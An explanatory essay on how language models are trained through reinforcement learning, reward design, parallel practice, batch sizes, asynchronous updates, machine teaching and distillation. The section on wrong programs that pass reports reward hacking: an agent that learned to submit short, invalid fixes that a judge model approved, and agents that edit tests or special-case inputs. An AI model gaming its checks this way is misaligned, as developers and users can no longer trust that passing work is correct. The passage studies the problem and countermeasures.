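The method requires a model that can understand its own mistakes. It helped larger models more than smaller ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned less from it than from GRPO.

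Training software can also find out by experiment which steps mattered. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects, using up to 50 actions per attempt. After an attempt, the training software returned to up to four decisions where the model had been uncertain, restored the files to their state at that point, and had the model take a different action and continue to the end. If the original attempt succeeded and the alternative failed, the original action received an advantage of 1. If both had the same result, it received 0.

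On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, the model fixed 41.7% after training with replayed decisions, compared with 36.4% after ordinary training. Replaying decisions raised the computation from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. But ordinary training reached only 36.7% when run for the same clock time, so the better feedback justified the extra computation.

### Rewarding speed as well as correctness

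Rewarding a model only for correctness does not train it to write fast programs. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a reward that first guides the model towards a correct program and then towards a fast one.

| Result of the attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| No usable code | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

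The lower steps of a graded score provide something to learn from when every attempt fails. If five of eight programs don't compile and the other three run but give wrong answers, all eight get the same pass-or-fail score, while the graded score is higher for the three that ran.

For a correct program, most of the score is the share of the gap between an ordinary program and an expert's that it closes:

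efficiency = (ordinary time − program's time) ÷ (ordinary time − expert's time)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. If the ordinary program takes 10 seconds, the expert's takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the efficiency is 6/8, or 0.75. Beating the ordinary program adds 0.16, for a total of 0.91, and matching the expert would add another 0.10. Using a share of the gap makes tasks comparable even if one takes milliseconds and another takes minutes.

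With this reward, a 32-billion-parameter model's share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6% on 306 unseen tasks, and its average efficiency rose from 8.1% to 38.6%, counting failures as zero. Training only on correctness produced almost as many correct programs (50.0%), but 37% of them were no faster than the ordinary program, compared with 15% for the model trained on speed. On a different benchmark, however, the speed-trained model's programs ran only 3.9% faster than the original model's. It also matched the expert on just 26% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on 51% without this training.

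The value of the lower steps is uncertain. Removing them cut the share of correct programs to 39.5%, but the correctness-only reward also lacked them and reached 50.0%. The comparisons used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Speed is also hard to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on the busy training machines. The programs' rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentile points, so a program could seem faster than most human solutions on one run and slower than most on the next. The original competition tests made this worse because they took an average of 0.09 seconds, so small delays could outweigh real differences in speed.

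Adding a reward for speed hardly helped until the researchers had built a reliable way to measure it. After standard training, 18.0% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions. Rewarding short running times on the original tests raised this share to at most 18.9%. The researchers then created tests with larger inputs, timed programs on separate machines, ranked each program against human solutions and made the training updates more stable. Together these changes raised the share to 31.3% without reducing correctness.

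### Models in place of tests

Good tests are scarce, and running them can be slow. One alternative is a judge, a model that reads a program and estimates how likely it is that the program is correct.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a judge on pairs of programs for the same problem, teaching it to give a higher score to the one that had passed all its tests. They then used the judge's scores to train other models, giving zero to any program that wasn't well formed. On four programming benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.6%, compared with 37.0% when trained on test results instead. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43.4% and 39.1%.

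A judge can provide better training feedback than the tests it was trained on, probably because its scores are graded. When two programs both fail, it can score a nearly correct one above a hopeless one. This helps only if the judge is good. With two earlier judges instead, the smaller model reached only 29.3% and 33.2%.

CodeScaler still depends on tests, since it learned from 24,000 problems with carefully checked ones, but it makes problems without tests useful for training too. Adding such problems, for a total of 44,000, raised the smaller model's average by about one more point. A model can also write the missing tests, but the same team found that these are less effective for training. A large collection with machine-made tests gave 33.5%, compared with 37.0% for the smaller collection with checked tests.

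Even running a large software project is difficult, because each one needs its own set of supporting software, often in particular versions, and many fail to install at all. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced running the program with a simulation. Ordinary software still handled reading and editing files, which takes little compute and has to be exact. When the agent tried to run something, one model predicted the output. When it submitted a fix, another model predicted the test report and decided whether the fix had passed.

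The larger version of the judge agreed with the real tests 77% of the time, and about 22% of the fixes it approved were wrong. Even so, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on simulated work raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and simulated reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. In a direct comparison using 5,700 examples from each source, training on simulated work improved a model about as much as training on work with real execution. But the simulator was also given the correct fix for every bug, which the agent could not see. It therefore makes practice cheaper on bugs that people have already fixed, and would probably be less accurate on new ones.

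### Wrong programs that pass

Every automatic score is a substitute for what the developer wants, and training makes a model better at raising that score. Competition problems in CodeContests have a median of one public test, so a program can pass and still be wrong. Chambon and colleagues added tests that catch more wrong programs and take longer to run, and a model trained for correctness alone improved from 43.5% to 46.9%.

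Tests that are good enough for easy tasks may be useless for hard ones, because even a few wrong passes can do a lot of damage when correct programs are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests wrongly pass 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 correct programs and 196 wrong ones pass, so almost half of what the model learns to repeat is wrong. If half the programs were correct, the same tests would pass only one wrong program for every fifty correct ones.

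Tests can also reject correct programs. A problem may have several valid answers but a test that accepts only one, or the result may depend on timing or on what else the machine is doing. Chambon and colleagues looked for such faults by running human solutions already marked correct or incorrect. When a solution marked correct failed a new test, the test, the marking or the whole problem could be at fault. Their cleaning reduced 12,275 problems to 2,723. Li and colleagues ran each of their bug-fixing tasks repeatedly and kept only those with consistent results.

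Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. It can happen without any intent by the model, because if a flaw lets a few bad attempts succeed, the updates make similar attempts more common. Sun and colleagues used a judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and within about 20 updates the agent began submitting short, invalid fixes that the judge approved. This didn't happen with a judge that reasoned first. In a separate evaluation, judges that didn't reason first agreed with real tests only 58% of the time, compared with 71% for those that did.

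Real tests are harder to fool than a model, but Gehring and colleagues still used private tests in their experiment to block an obvious trick. An agent with access to a whole project has more ways to cheat, such as editing the tests or writing special cases for their inputs. Developers can keep some tests out of its reach and look for suspicious changes, but they can only block the tricks they have thought of.

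Better feedback also tends to be slower. In Chambon and colleagues' training problems, 99% of the original tests finished within about half a second, compared with 3.7 seconds for the tests they built to measure speed. Real projects can have thousands of tests, and an agent may need to run them many times in one attempt.

Some qualities, such as maintainability, have no good test. A program can pass every test and still repeat the same calculation in ten places, so that a programmer who later changes only nine of them introduces a bug. Automatic tools can count repeated lines or long functions, but a model could score well on these measures by splitting the code into pieces that make no sense. A better measure would be how much work the next change takes, but that may not be clear for months. Developers could simulate this by asking another model to add features later, though each attempt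 would then require much more computation. Without such feedback, a model that practises on correctness probably learns little about maintainability, just as Jing and colleagues' model, trained only for correctness, often wrote slow programs.

### Easy to check but hard to learn

The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a "verifier's law", which in its simplest form is the claim that machines will quickly learn whatever is easy to check. Programming seems to support it, but some tasks are very easy to check and still very hard to learn.

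Hübotter and colleagues studied nine such problems from LiveCodeBench. A computer could check any solution, but fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts by their 8-billion-parameter model contained a success. Fewer than one attempt in 2,000 therefore succeeded. At that rate, more than 99% of GRPO's groups of 16 would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Error messages helped because they let the model learn before it had solved anything. With self-distillation, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time. Independent attempts by the unchanged model succeeded 42% of the time, and a long conversation that included past error messages succeeded 36% of the time. Self-distillation also solved one problem that the other two methods did not, after 321 attempts. These rates exclude problems that none of the three methods solved.

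In the extreme case of guessing a password, checking a guess takes almost no time, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A password of twelve random letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 100,000 years. No training method can improve on this, because a random password has no pattern to learn.

If a model makes attempts one at a time and learns nothing from failures, the average time to its first success is

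time to make and check one attempt ÷ pass rate

If each attempt at a task takes one second and one in a million passes, the first success takes about twelve days on average. If each attempt takes ten minutes and one in ten passes, the first success takes 100 minutes on average. Attempts at the second task take 600 times as long, but the first success comes about 170 times sooner.

The pass rate depends on the model as well as the task. A stronger model might solve many of those nine problems in a few tries, and could then learn from ordinary scores. Wei's law is therefore most reliable when a model can already do the task occasionally or when a failed attempt shows how to improve the next one, and easy checking alone can't ensure either condition.

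## Practice in parallel, and the steps that must come one after another

A developer with enough chips can make many attempts at once. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast that by 2030 a developer could run a million copies of one language model, each learning at human speed, and combine what they learned. In a day the copies would gather a million days of experience, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500 years.

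The forecast assumes that all the copies have identical weights, so a change based on one copy's experience also improves the others. It also assumes there is enough hardware to run them. Steinhardt estimated that the chips needed to train a 2030 model could then run about 1.5 million copies of it at human speed, and a chatbot serving a million people at once would need similar capacity. The forecast also assumes that a training update can average the lessons of a million copies without wasting much of their experience.

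One objection is that a million people's first day in a trade is not the same as 2,500 years of one career. Suppose a million apprentices each spend a day in a carpentry workshop and then pool what they learned. They would know a great deal about beginners' mistakes, including accidents that happen to one beginner in 100,000, but almost nothing about fitting a staircase, because nobody got that far. A single carpenter eventually learns to fit one, because each day's work builds on what the earlier days taught.

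Copies of a model can do better than the apprentices by combining their lessons many times a day and continuing from the improved version. How much they gain from a day of parallel practice therefore depends on how many updates fit into the day and how much experience each update can use.

### How many examples one update can use

A training update moves the parameters in a direction computed from a batch of examples. The direction from a single example is noisy, because it reflects that example's quirks as well as what it shares with other examples. Averaging the directions from *B* examples divides the variance of this noise by *B*.

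McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this helps. A noisier direction calls for a smaller step. If an update based on unlimited examples would lower the loss by ΔL_max, the best update based on *B* examples lowers it by an average of

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

The noise scale, *B_noise*, is roughly the variance between individual examples' directions divided by the squared length of the average direction. Doubling a batch much smaller than this nearly doubles the progress, but doubling a much larger one adds almost nothing, just as asking a million more people hardly improves an opinion poll of a million.

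It follows that the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance is about

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

Multiplying by *B* gives the number of examples:

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

*S_min* is the fewest updates training can need, with batches of unlimited size, and *E_min* is the fewest examples it can need, with very small batches. The critical batch size, *B_crit*, is *E_min* divided by *S_min*. At this size, training needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times this size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum updates and 11 times the minimum examples. Increasing the batch to a hundred times the critical size would save only another 8% of the updates and use about nine times as many examples.

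The derivation assumes a simple training method and a perfectly chosen step size, but the equations fitted most of the team's experiments on images, text and games. The critical size ranged from 20 for a small image network to at least 10 million observations for five-player teams in the video game Dota 2. The team expected large critical sizes for difficult tasks with rare rewards or long delays, so the hardest skills may benefit from the most copies.

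The critical size also typically grew at least tenfold during training. Early on, most examples lead to similar changes, so a few are enough to find the direction. Later, the remaining errors are more varied, so it takes more of them. Extra copies therefore help least at the beginning, which supports the objection about apprentices.

### Measurements on language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size at different points in the training of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training saved versions of each model with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale underestimated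 the critical size by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor shortcut for these models. By starting with small batches and doubling their size twice, the team trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the equations fit language models well except at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. The minimum number of updates must then grow at the same rate. With a hundred times as much text, a developer can use batches about ten times larger but still needs about ten times as many updates.

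Bergsma and colleagues quote a similar formula from earlier work, which gives a critical batch of about 30 million tokens for a training run of 10 trillion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need about 340,000 updates and last 39 days if each update took ten seconds. The formula comes from experiments with a small model, so this is a large extrapolation.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

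L = E + A/N^a + B/M^b + C/K^c

*N* is again the number of parameters, *M* is the number of tokens in a batch and *K* is the number of updates. If the batch grows without limit, the third term disappears but the last one stays the same. More data in each update therefore can't make up for too few updates, although a larger model can partly compensate. The formula also avoids a mistake in the older equations, which imply that a batch of one example makes the best use of data. In practice, very small batches do worse. However, on one of two collections of training runs, the fitted value of *E* was about zero, which is impossible for real text. The formula is therefore more reliable about batch sizes than about the effect of model size.

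Practice can require surprisingly few updates. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on two AIME competitions. They compared different batch sizes on the same chips, taking larger steps with larger batches.

| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
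|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The team tested the model only at intervals, so the counts are approximate. Larger batches, up to 8,192 attempts per update, saved time even without more chips, because a chip can load the model's weights once and use them for many attempts. Step size also mattered, since doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without taking larger steps increased the number of attempts needed by 67%.

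The largest batch needed nearly twice as many attempts as the smallest, so the critical size here was probably about 30,000 attempts. If a million copies each made one attempt per update, the batch would be about 30 times that size. McCandlish and colleagues' equations imply that the copies would use about 31 times as many attempts as necessary, so 2,500 years of practice would teach about as much as 80 years in small batches. The waste would be smaller for skills with a larger critical size.

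### The floor on clock time

If each update has to wait for attempts by the latest version of the model, training takes at least

number of updates × (length of an attempt + time to compute the update)

The slowest attempt in each batch determines how long the batch takes, and running extra copies can't make that attempt finish sooner. A thousand updates based on one-hour attempts take about 42 days, even if the updates themselves take no time. A hundred updates based on one-week attempts take 700 days, or almost two years.

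The table shows how quickly this floor rises. Li and colleagues' fastest run used 15 updates, and Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 7,400.

| Length of an attempt | 15 updates | 100 updates | 1,000 updates | 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 5 days |
| 1 hour | 15 hours | 4 days | 42 days | 10 months |
| 1 week | 15 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years | 142 years |

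Products in use have a similar limit. Cursor needs at least an hour and a half to release each version of the model that suggests edits and collect responses, so it can make at most 16 updates a day, each using up to about 25 million requests.

The relevant length is the time the machine takes, which may be much less than a person would need. Developers can also run fewer copies of a model, each at a higher speed. Steinhardt estimated that spreading a model's calculations over more chips could make it *k*² times as fast, while reducing the total output of those chips by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, chips that had been running 125 copies could run one copy 25 times as fast. This speeds up writing tokens, which a model has to do one after another, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a slow test or a customer's reply.

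### Learning from out-of-date attempts

Chips that finish their attempts early sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some chips make attempts continuously while others keep updating the model. By the time an attempt is ready to learn from, the model may have been updated several times. The number of updates since the attempt began is called its lag, or staleness.

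In principle, this lowers the minimum training time. A developer who accepts a lag of up to eight updates can update the model eight times in the time one attempt takes. A thousand updates based on one-hour attempts would then take about five days instead of 42.

The gains in published systems are smaller but useful. *Relax* (2026) reports that an earlier system, AReaL, trained up to 2.77 times as fast. In *RLAX* (2025), accepting attempts up to 32 updates old instead of 16 reduced the average time per update from 75 seconds to 45. Khatri and colleagues found that asynchronous training reached much the same ceiling as a method with more idle time, and that a maximum lag of eight updates worked best. In their set-up, the chips making attempts switched to new weights as soon as they were ready, so different parts of one attempt could come from different versions of the model.

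Too much lag can ruin a model. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Training was stable with no lag, but performance collapsed after about 220 updates with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16 and 130 with a lag of 32. Out-of-date attempts led successive updates to push the parameters in much the same direction, so the model overshot. Their correction shrinks the part of an update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. This brought accuracy close to that of training without lag.

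Taking smaller steps also helps, but it may cancel the benefit of asynchronous training. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent new weights to the chips making attempts only after a fixed number of updates. The largest safe step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Eight updates at an eighth of the size move the parameters no further than one full-sized update. If this pattern holds generally, asynchronous training without a correction keeps chips busy but does little to lower the floor for long attempts. It could still help if the usual step size is well below the safe limit. Smaller steps sometimes only delayed a collapse, so a long period of improvement did not guarantee that training was stable.

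A small lag seems mostly harmless. In *DORA* (2026), attempts one update old succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. But long attempts are more likely to be out of date and tend to come from harder problems. Among problems of similar difficulty, the difference was less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the older attempts were no worse, but weaker evidence that the model learned as much from them.

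*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing more lag slowed learning early in training. It also points out that long attempts can become out of date because the model goes through several updates while they run. A strict limit on lag therefore tends to discard the longest attempts, which may be the ones a model most needs for learning long tasks.

### Replacing long tasks with short ones

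A developer can also avoid most of the waiting by practising on shorter tasks. A thousand updates on one-hour tasks followed by five on one-week tasks would take about 77 days, while a thousand updates on one-week tasks would take 19 years.

Short practice tasks may be poor substitutes for a long one. Suppose a model has to move a company's billing system to new software, which takes a week. The developer could divide the job into one-hour parts, each with its own tests. The model might then learn to choose a database layout that passes the tests for an early part but makes a later part impossible. Starting some practice from a half-finished project would teach the model about the later stages, but a project left half-finished by skilled programmers may look very different from the model's own work at that point.

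The developer could instead train another network to predict, after an hour, whether the whole job will succeed. The model would then learn from those predictions, including the wrong ones. Khatri and colleagues found a similar trade-off with shorter attempts, which sped up early progress but lowered the ceiling on performance.

### Moving data and waiting for the world

Copies can share what they learn only as fast as their connections allow. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabytes a second could deliver a new version in 20 seconds, while an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection would need about four and a half hours. Sending experience back is much easier, since a million tokens of text take up only about four megabytes.

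Computing an update is harder to split among chips, because each chip works on part of the batch and they have to combine their results before the next update. Good connections between the chips can keep the delay small. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues increased the number of chips training an image network from 8 to 256 and the batch size by the same factor. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, so 32 times as many chips made training 29 times as fast.

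Faster connections don't help with experiments that happen outside a computer. A million copies could plan a million trials of a new crop, but the trials would need land, and the results would still arrive only after the harvest. When each round of trials takes a growing season, the number of rounds matters more than the number of trials.

Running more tests in each round can reduce the number of rounds, but it greatly increases the total number of tests. Suppose a programmer wants to find which of a million successive changes to a program introduced a fault, and each test takes a day. One machine can find the change in 20 days, with 20 tests, by always testing the version in the middle of the remaining range. With 999 machines, the programmer could test 999 evenly spaced versions on the first day, narrow the search to 1,000 changes, and find the right one on the second day. That would take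 1,998 tests, and finishing in one day would take almost a million.

This works because the programmer can list every possible answer before starting, which a biologist usually can't do when the next experiment depends on a surprising result from the last one.

### Combining what separate copies learned

In 2021 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a developer could take ten identical copies of a model, have each spend an hour on something different, and then merge them into one model that had learned everything. One copy might read a book about trucks, another watch a programme about baking and a third build a sandcastle in virtual reality. The merged model would have to be no worse than if it had done the ten things in turn.

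Byrnes asked whether copies of a future brain-like learning algorithm could study different subjects in parallel and then be merged. He was cautiously optimistic, provided the subjects were different enough and the copies merged often. Animals can't split and merge themselves, so evolution would never have favoured this ability, even if the brain's way of learning allowed it. The fact that brains can't do it therefore doesn't show that a similar algorithm couldn't.

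For today's neural networks, the answer depends on how often the copies merge. If they combine their changes after every update, the result is the same as training one model on a batch that contains all their examples. This differs slightly from learning the lessons in turn, because a model that had just learned about trucks would respond a little differently to the lesson on baking. For one small step on each lesson, the difference is approximately

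η² × H₂g₁

Here η is the step size and *g₁* is the gradient from the first lesson, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The matrix *H₂* describes how the second lesson's gradient changes as the parameters move. If the lessons are mostly unrelated, *H₂g₁* is close to zero and merging loses almost nothing. Otherwise the mismatch grows roughly as the square of the distance the copies have moved apart. Merging once after a hundred small steps causes about 10,000 times the mismatch of a single step, while merging after every step causes a total of about 100 times the single-step mismatch.

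Merging copies by averaging their weights is therefore risky if they have trained separately for a long time. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and must learn to double numbers. One copy might learn the weights 4 and 0.5, and the other 0.5 and 4. Both work, but averaging them gives 2.25 and 2.25, which multiplies the input by about five. Averaging real models often works if they started from the same pretrained weights and haven't moved far, but it becomes less reliable as they move apart. Distilling the copies into one model avoids the problem. Distillation kept most of the benefit of Kim and colleagues' eight-model ensemble, but all eight had trained on the same text, so it was an easier test than Byrnes's.

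A model also has to keep its old skills as it learns new ones. This is called continual learning, and today's models don't do this reliably. Cheng and colleagues' model, for example, lost some of its other skills when it practised only mathematics. The usual remedy is to mix old material with the new. Parallel practice makes this easy, because one batch can contain examples from every copy's subject. For unrelated subjects, ten copies that merge after every update may even do better than one model that studies the subjects in turn, because the single model could forget earlier subjects while learning later ones.

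Copies can also learn without changing their weights, by keeping their experience in the prompt. At 40,000 tokens a day, a month's experience is 1.2 million tokens and three years' is 44 million. A single copy might fit its experience in a very long prompt, but a million copies would together produce 40 billion tokens a day, so they would have to share short notes or saved programs instead. Anything a copy didn't write down would stay with that copy.

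### Skills that depend on earlier ones

Merging can't help when no copy is ready to learn the skill. Byrnes gave the example that people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation long before the more abstract parts of algebra. If ten unrelated skills each take a week, ten groups of copies can learn them all in a week, but if each skill requires the previous one, learning all ten takes ten weeks.

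Many copies can sometimes make up for a missing skill by luck. If a model gets each step right half the time, a million copies attempting a 20-step task once each would produce about one success. On a 40-step task, each attempt has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. If each round of a million attempts took an hour, the first success would take more than a century on average.

If the model first practised on the 20-step task until it got 90% of steps right, and this accuracy carried over to the 40-step task, it would complete the longer task 1.5% of the time. A million copies would then produce about 15,000 successes to learn from in the first hour. Learning the easier task first could save a century of failed attempts, even though it adds a stage that must come first.

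Some chains of skills may be shorter for machines than for people, because pretraining has already covered many of the early stages. A model that has read thousands of textbooks doesn't need to relearn multiplication before it practises algebra. The chains are probably longest where each stage creates the material for the next, as when a scientist has to build an instrument and learn to interpret its readings before finding out which experiment is worth doing. Byrnes did not know whether parallel experience could shorten thirty years of learning to fifteen, five or two, and nobody has since measured the effect for a whole profession.

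## Teaching: teacher models, lesson order and the supply of human expertise

A model that learns by trial and error makes many attempts that teach it very little. Someone who already has the skill can often speed up its learning by choosing the examples it sees. Teaching here means choosing examples for this purpose, whether the teacher is a person, another model or a program that picks tasks. In simple cases, researchers can calculate how much faster a model would learn with a perfect teacher.

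### Finding a cut-off on a line

Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "no" if it lies below some cut-off and "yes" otherwise. A learner must locate the cut-off to within one part in a thousand. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding it.

The learner could receive random numbers, each labelled "yes" or "no". The cut-off must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With *n* random numbers, the typical gap between neighbours is 1/*n*, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples.

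A learner that picks its own questions can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range, as a programmer might when searching a list of changes for the faulty one. Ten answers narrow the range by a factor of 1,024.

A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 0.3 can show the learner 0.2995 labelled "no" and 0.3005 labelled "yes". Two examples are enough even for a precision of one part in a billion, if the teacher picks them close enough to the cut-off.

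Picking out one of 1,000 positions takes about ten bits of information, however the learner gets them. The questioner gets them one answer at a time, while the teacher conveys them all through the position of the two examples. Most random examples fall far from the cut-off, where the learner can already predict the label, so they add almost no information.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this idea exact. They start with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. A teaching sequence is a list of labelled examples that fits the true rule and no other rule in the set. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the rule that is hardest to teach:

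teaching dimension = max over rules of (length of the rule's shortest teaching sequence)

The teaching dimension is 2 for cut-offs among 1,000 fixed points. On a continuous line, no finite list of examples identifies an exact cut-off, so the learner has to accept a small error.

Some simple rules are hard to teach. Suppose a building has 1,000 smoke alarms, and either all of them work or exactly one is broken. If alarm 412 is broken, the teacher can show this with one example. If they all work, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any alarm left out could be the broken one. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, but it would fall to 1 if the learner already knew that one alarm was broken. For the same reason, it is hard to teach by example that a rule has no exceptions.

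Finding the shortest lesson can also be hard. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that eliminates them all. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that for one natural kind of rule, even calculating the length of the shortest lesson is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For another kind, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

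Goldman and Kearns required a lesson to work for any learner that respects the examples, partly so that teacher and learner couldn't agree on a secret code. Machine teaching, the approach that Zhu and colleagues describe, instead designs a lesson for a particular learner. The teacher chooses the lesson that minimises

risk(what the learner learns from the lesson) + η × cost(lesson)

The risk measures how far the learner ends up from the teacher's goal. The cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives it.

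The best lesson for a particular learner can contain false examples. Suppose the learner has to find the multiplier in *y* = 2*x*. From the single example *x* = 1, *y* = 2, a learner that only fits the data gets 2. Many learners also pull their parameters towards zero, for example through weight decay. With a pull of strength 0.1, such a learner gets 2/1.1, or about 1.82, from the same example. A teacher who knows this can instead show it the false example *x* = 1, *y* = 2.2, from which it gets exactly 2.

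### Why real teachers need more examples

Nobody can design such a lesson for a language model, because nobody can predict exactly how an example will change billions of parameters, let alone search all the possible lessons. Each training step also changes the parameters only slightly, so two examples can't teach a network much, however well the teacher chooses them. And experts with tacit skills can recognise good work without being able to state the rule they want to teach.

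People don't follow the theory even when they could. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable, so the two on either side of the boundary were in plain view. Nobody started with objects near the boundary. Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least, and the average teacher showed about eight photographs. (The robot only pretended to learn.)

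Starting with clear cases may be sensible, because the robot doesn't know which feature matters, and two objects near the boundary might differ more in colour than in graspability. The researchers analysed a learner that picks at random from the one-feature rules that fit the examples. If the relevant feature is the only one, the best pair of examples lies right at the cut-off. But suppose the cut-off is at 0.5 and the two examples also differ by a third of the range on each of ten irrelevant features. By the researchers' formula, the learner then makes the fewest errors if the examples lie at about 0.06 and 0.94 on the relevant feature.

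### Teacher models

Since nobody can find the few perfect examples for a language model, developers give it a great many ordinary ones, often from a stronger model. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher model writes solutions and the student trains on them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, after which the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger training set, 77.4 billion tokens for a 9-billion-parameter student.

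A student model that trains only on its teacher's solutions never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover and makes more errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

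On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student make the attempts. The teacher model reads each attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's reward is

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

The self-distillation from error messages described earlier uses the same arithmetic, but there the teacher is the student itself with extra information.

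In one of the lab's examples, the student model was asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low grades to the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

The lab measured the savings in computation on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 400,000 written solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with more written solutions would take about two million of them and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher had to write them first. These ratios leave out the first 400,000 solutions, which both methods need. Including them reduces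 the saving to a factor of about 3.4 to 4.4.

Distillation saves even more computation when compared with reinforcement learning. The lab trained a model on mathematics with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than ten updates, using 50 to 100 times less computation. It could do so only because the first model's training had already found what works, and that training still requires the full amount of computation.

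### When a stronger teacher fails

A teacher model that scores higher than its student can still make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning. They paired it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher but had not had that training. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. The two teachers had learned from similar data, so they assigned high probabilities to similar tokens, and both undid the student's gains from reinforcement learning.

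The team concluded that a good teacher needs a skill the student lacks and a way of working through problems similar to the student's. When two teachers had roughly equal scores, the student learned more from the one whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own. Training the student first on the teacher's written solutions increased the overlap and made some failing runs succeed. The teacher's grades became less reliable later in long attempts, so the method may work less well for tasks that take hours or days.

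### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that perfectly imitated one teacher would only match it. A student can still do better by learning from several teachers, or by practising with a verifier afterwards.

Many developers now train separate specialists from one starting model and then distil them into a single student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. In *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a student learned from six extensively trained specialists. It recovered 97.0% of their average improvement over the starting model and beat the visual perception specialist on visual perception, 62.9 to 61.6. Results vary by skill, though. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a student scored 4.1 points above the best teacher on one test but 6.3 points below it on a test that required searching the web.

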